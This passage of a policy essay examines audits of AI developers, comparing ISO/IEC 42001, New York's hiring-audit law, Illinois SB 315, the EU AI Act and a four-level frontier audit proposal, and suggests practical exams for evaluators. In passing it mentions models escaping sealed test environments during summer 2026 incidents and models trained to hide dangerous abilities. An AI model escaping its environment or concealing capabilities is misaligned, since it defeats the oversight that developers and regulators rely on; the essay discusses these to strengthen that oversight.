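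The certificate seems worth having as a minimum, as long as regulators don't treat it as evidence that a developer has catastrophic risks under control. The EU doesn't appear to be making that mistake. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and demanded more.

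## What kind of audit or credential would do more?

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would need several changes at once to do more. Auditors report more honestly when the client neither picks nor pays them and someone may repeat their measurements, as in Gujarat. They learn more from testing a system than from reading about it, provided the audit covers the dangerous systems. Nuclear inspectors also receive data between visits, which would matter even more for AI models because developers replace them within months. Finally, failing the audit has to have consequences that the organisation wants to avoid.

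The case for testing rests partly on common sense, but *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) provides a small example. The researchers rebuilt a system from an art installation that recognises emotions in faces, then assessed it against a detailed catalogue of criteria. They first found that the data included too little information about people's race and age to check whether the system was fair. Technical tests then revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance, which a review of documents alone could have missed. The researchers assessed only their own copy of one very simple model, so we can't infer from this how often testing finds something new.

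Existing schemes make these choices quite differently.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | New York City's Local Law 144 | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The company | The employer | The developer | Officials can evaluate models themselves |
| Does anyone re-check the work? | Accreditation bodies assess certifiers | The city can review published audits | No requirement | No outside auditor to re-check |
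| Tests or documents? | Mostly documents and interviews | Statistics on who gets through | Largely up to the auditor | Either |
| What is in scope? | Whatever the company chooses | Tools the employer considers covered | All large models, including internal use | General-purpose models, with research in dispute |
| How often? | Yearly, with a full audit every three years | Yearly | Yearly from 2028 | When officials decide |
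| What follows a failure? | The company can lose its certificate | No pass mark, but fines for having no audit | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |

### Compulsory AI audits in New York

New York City was the first place in the world to make bias audits of commercial algorithms compulsory. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by race and sex, and to publish the results. The law shows how organisations respond when they have to get an AI audit, although hiring tools won't cause a catastrophe.

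For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to job applicants. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. If two employers use identical software but give its scores different weight, only one may need an audit.

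Employers also have a reason not to publish. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, but publishing a bad result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost far more.

This may explain why the published results look so good. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through, the ratio of the two rates is 0.8, the level below which US regulators usually suspect discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the 386 ratios that Wright's team collected were above 0.8. An employer with a worse ratio could decide that its tool wasn't covered after all, or not publish the audit.

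Gerchick and colleagues later analysed all 116 audits they could find, which covered only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Many audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the result considerably. Suppose that in the example above, another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected. Then only 40 of 120 women got through, and the ratio is 0.67 rather than 0.8.

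The law's rules specify which ratios an audit must report but leave much else unspecified. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that auditors have to work out for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Official checks of the audits were weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by the state Comptroller. The city agency that enforces the law had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

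Nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. A law for frontier developers can avoid some of its faults quite easily, because there are few such companies and their revenue is easier to check than how much a recruiter relies on a score.

### The Illinois audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates had wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law kept it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

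The law, SB 315, is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Starting in 2028, its audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

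The law sets the scope, which is much wider than that of the certificates described earlier. The framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of models the developer uses only internally. An internal research model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach would be covered if it was large enough.

The rules on independence are weaker. The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These restrictions stop a developer from paying for a pass, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The Act also lets a developer keep the same auditor indefinitely, although factory auditors reported fewer problems on return visits.

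Auditors have good access in principle. They are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require them to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are reasonable for a document about biological weapons, but if a developer applied them to everything, an auditor would struggle to collect the evidence for an unwelcome finding.

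The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. It must also list the auditors, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

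The developer makes the redactions itself. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must explain its reasons as far as it can. The state's emergency agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so they may know little more than the public about the most serious findings. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants polluted less because the regulator received accurate figures and could act on them.

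The law shares its main weakness with ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, but the developer writes that framework and decides how much risk is acceptable. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are no agreed detailed criteria yet for auditing frontier AI. One auditor might repeat the developer's tests while another only reads the reports, and both could plausibly claim to have followed the law.

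A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than a day. The Act also doesn't require a developer to withdraw a model after a bad audit. Bad publicity would probably worry a developer more than the penalty.

Changing who appoints the auditor would probably be the cheapest improvement. Illinois is already set to charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. The state could add the auditors' fees to that charge, assign auditors at random, and pay a second team to repeat some of their work.

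### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), gives the fullest proposal for what the auditor should do. It distinguishes four levels of audit by how much auditors can see and how far they have to trust the company. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What auditors could find | What they would miss | Cost |
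|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Careless practice and selective reporting of tests | Problems in systems they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
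| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even about small training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. As of January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

Level 2 seems to be the lowest level at which auditors would have had a reasonable chance of finding the problems behind the incidents of summer 2026. At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their test environments had no internet access. At level 2, auditors read samples of testing logs, ask about earlier incidents and interview staff in several departments. They might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring some of its riskiest tests, if those tests were in the sample. At level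 3, they would also have continuous access to internal messages about safety, so they might have seen the warning in May. But OpenAI's own staff missed its significance, and outsiders could have missed it too.

The proposal also deals with audits going out of date. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when these changed. That suits frontier AI much better than a certificate that lasts three years.

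Brundage and colleagues warn that "auditee pays" arrangements can turn into rubber-stamping. They list insurers, a regulator-run pool and an industry levy as other ways to pay auditors, but don't recommend a particular one. They wanted progress by the end of 2026. Illinois wrote the auditee-pays arrangement into law in July 2026.

Many of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models or would benefit from more demand for audits, so their support for audits is unsurprising. They also know the work better than almost anyone else. More importantly, nobody has shown that an audit at any of these levels prevents harm. The levels describe what auditors should be able to find, and what happens next depends on who can make the company fix the problems.

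### Government evaluators and insurers

Governments can avoid the client-pays problem by doing the audits themselves. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate the most capable models. So far, the Commission's AI Office has mainly asked questions. According to Constantin, it sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world, asking about security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models can break out of the environments they run in, as happened in the summer. But the Commission may be unable to insist on an answer to that question if the Act's research exemption covers testing.

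In the United States, a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in December 2026. An evaluator who is there every week can notice a problem long before a yearly auditor would. But evaluators who spend years with the same colleagues might become lenient, so it would make sense to rotate them between companies.

Insurers have a different reason to want accurate assessments, because they pay when something goes wrong. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, links certification to insurance. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that insurers are also starting to consider a company's AI audits and other checks when they decide what to cover.

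This could work well for ordinary losses, such as an agent that issues refunds it shouldn't. It is less promising for catastrophes, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $50 million and a catastrophe does $10 billion of damage, the insurer bears 0.5% of the cost. It therefore has little more reason to prevent that catastrophe than any other $50 million loss. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with the risks of using AI systems, and less with those of developing frontier models. Some insurers are moving to exclude harm from AI altogether.

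### Certifying the auditors

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by DSIT in September 2025, considered three ways to improve the quality of outside checks on AI: certifying or registering the professionals, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. The government decided to start with the professionals. According to Wiggin (2025), it thought the market too young for general rules about what makes a good firm. Certifying methods and accrediting firms remain longer-term goals, Burges Salmon reports. By June 2026 the government's consortium was at work, with BCS, the professional body for computing, leading on professional certification.

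The government's diagnosis seems right. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) also found the field fragmented and largely ad hoc. But if it is too early to say what a good firm does, deciding what auditors should know may be nearly as hard. A credential also doesn't change auditors' incentives, which were the problem with Gujarat's certified auditors. Nor does it solve the problem of access to information, which ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* lists among the difficulties auditors face.

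Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered credential. Everyone would show basic competence in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or testing for dangerous capabilities. This would be more relevant to catastrophic risk than existing AI governance credentials.

### Would a practical examination be better?

Doctors' written exam scores predicted patient deaths, but their trainers' ratings didn't. So a practical assessment isn't automatically better than a knowledge test, especially if it relies on a supervisor's impression.

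An exam for model evaluators could instead use problems with known answers. Examiners might train a model to hide a dangerous ability, or leave an internet connection open in a supposedly sealed test environment, and count how many of these faults a candidate finds. They should also deduct marks for false alarms, since otherwise a candidate could pass by reporting everything as a fault.

Such an examination would need many planted faults. If there were ten and candidates had to find seven, a weak evaluator who finds 60% of faults on average would pass 38% of the time, and a good one who finds 80% would fail 12% of the time. With 40 faults and a pass mark of 28, these figures fall to 13% and 4%. But if each fault takes half a day to find, the longer examination would last four working weeks. A written test would take much less time, so it would make a sensible first stage.

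A practical examination of this kind would probably better predict the performance of people who test models, because it closely resembles their work. It might add little for those who mainly review a company's policies. Nobody seems to have compared results from either kind of examination with how well evaluators do in real audits. Examiners would also have to keep inventing new faults as models change.

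### Objections

There may be too few people to do these audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for outside organisations that evaluate frontier AI. If ten developers each needed ten auditors for six months a year, that would take the equivalent of 50 full-time auditors, which seems manageable, but having several teams audit all ten continuously would not be. Illinois has allowed about a year and a half to train more auditors, and universities have many researchers with the technical skills. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a riskier approach by requiring developers that sign it to have outside evaluations only so far as they can find qualified evaluators, which gives them little reason to look hard.

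Auditors in a small field also find it harder to stay independent of the companies they audit. Accounting rules often treat a client that provides more than 10–15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence, but an audit firm with five equal clients gets 20% from each. Many of the best experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning such shares and require everyone else to disclose theirs. They also want a non-profit body to inspect the auditors under government-approved standards. Illinois has no such body, but the United States created one for the auditors of listed companies after the Enron scandal.

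Giving auditors access could lead to a leak of a model or of information about weapons. That risk doesn't justify keeping auditors out, because companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict rules. There are also techniques for testing a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but developers have tried them only on small systems that aren't in use.

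Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just falls under the Illinois law, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The same cost could stop a small company from releasing a product, which is a good reason to exempt companies below some threshold. But a threshold based on revenue would also exempt a well-funded developer that sells nothing, however dangerous its models were.

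A stronger objection is that standards may be fixed too early. They can take years to revise, while models change within months, and companies tend to optimise for whatever the auditor measures. But if everything is left open, developers can look for the auditor with the most convenient interpretation. Legislators could let auditors choose the tests but fix who appoints the auditors, what they may see and who repeats their work, because those rules would not go out of date when the next model appears.
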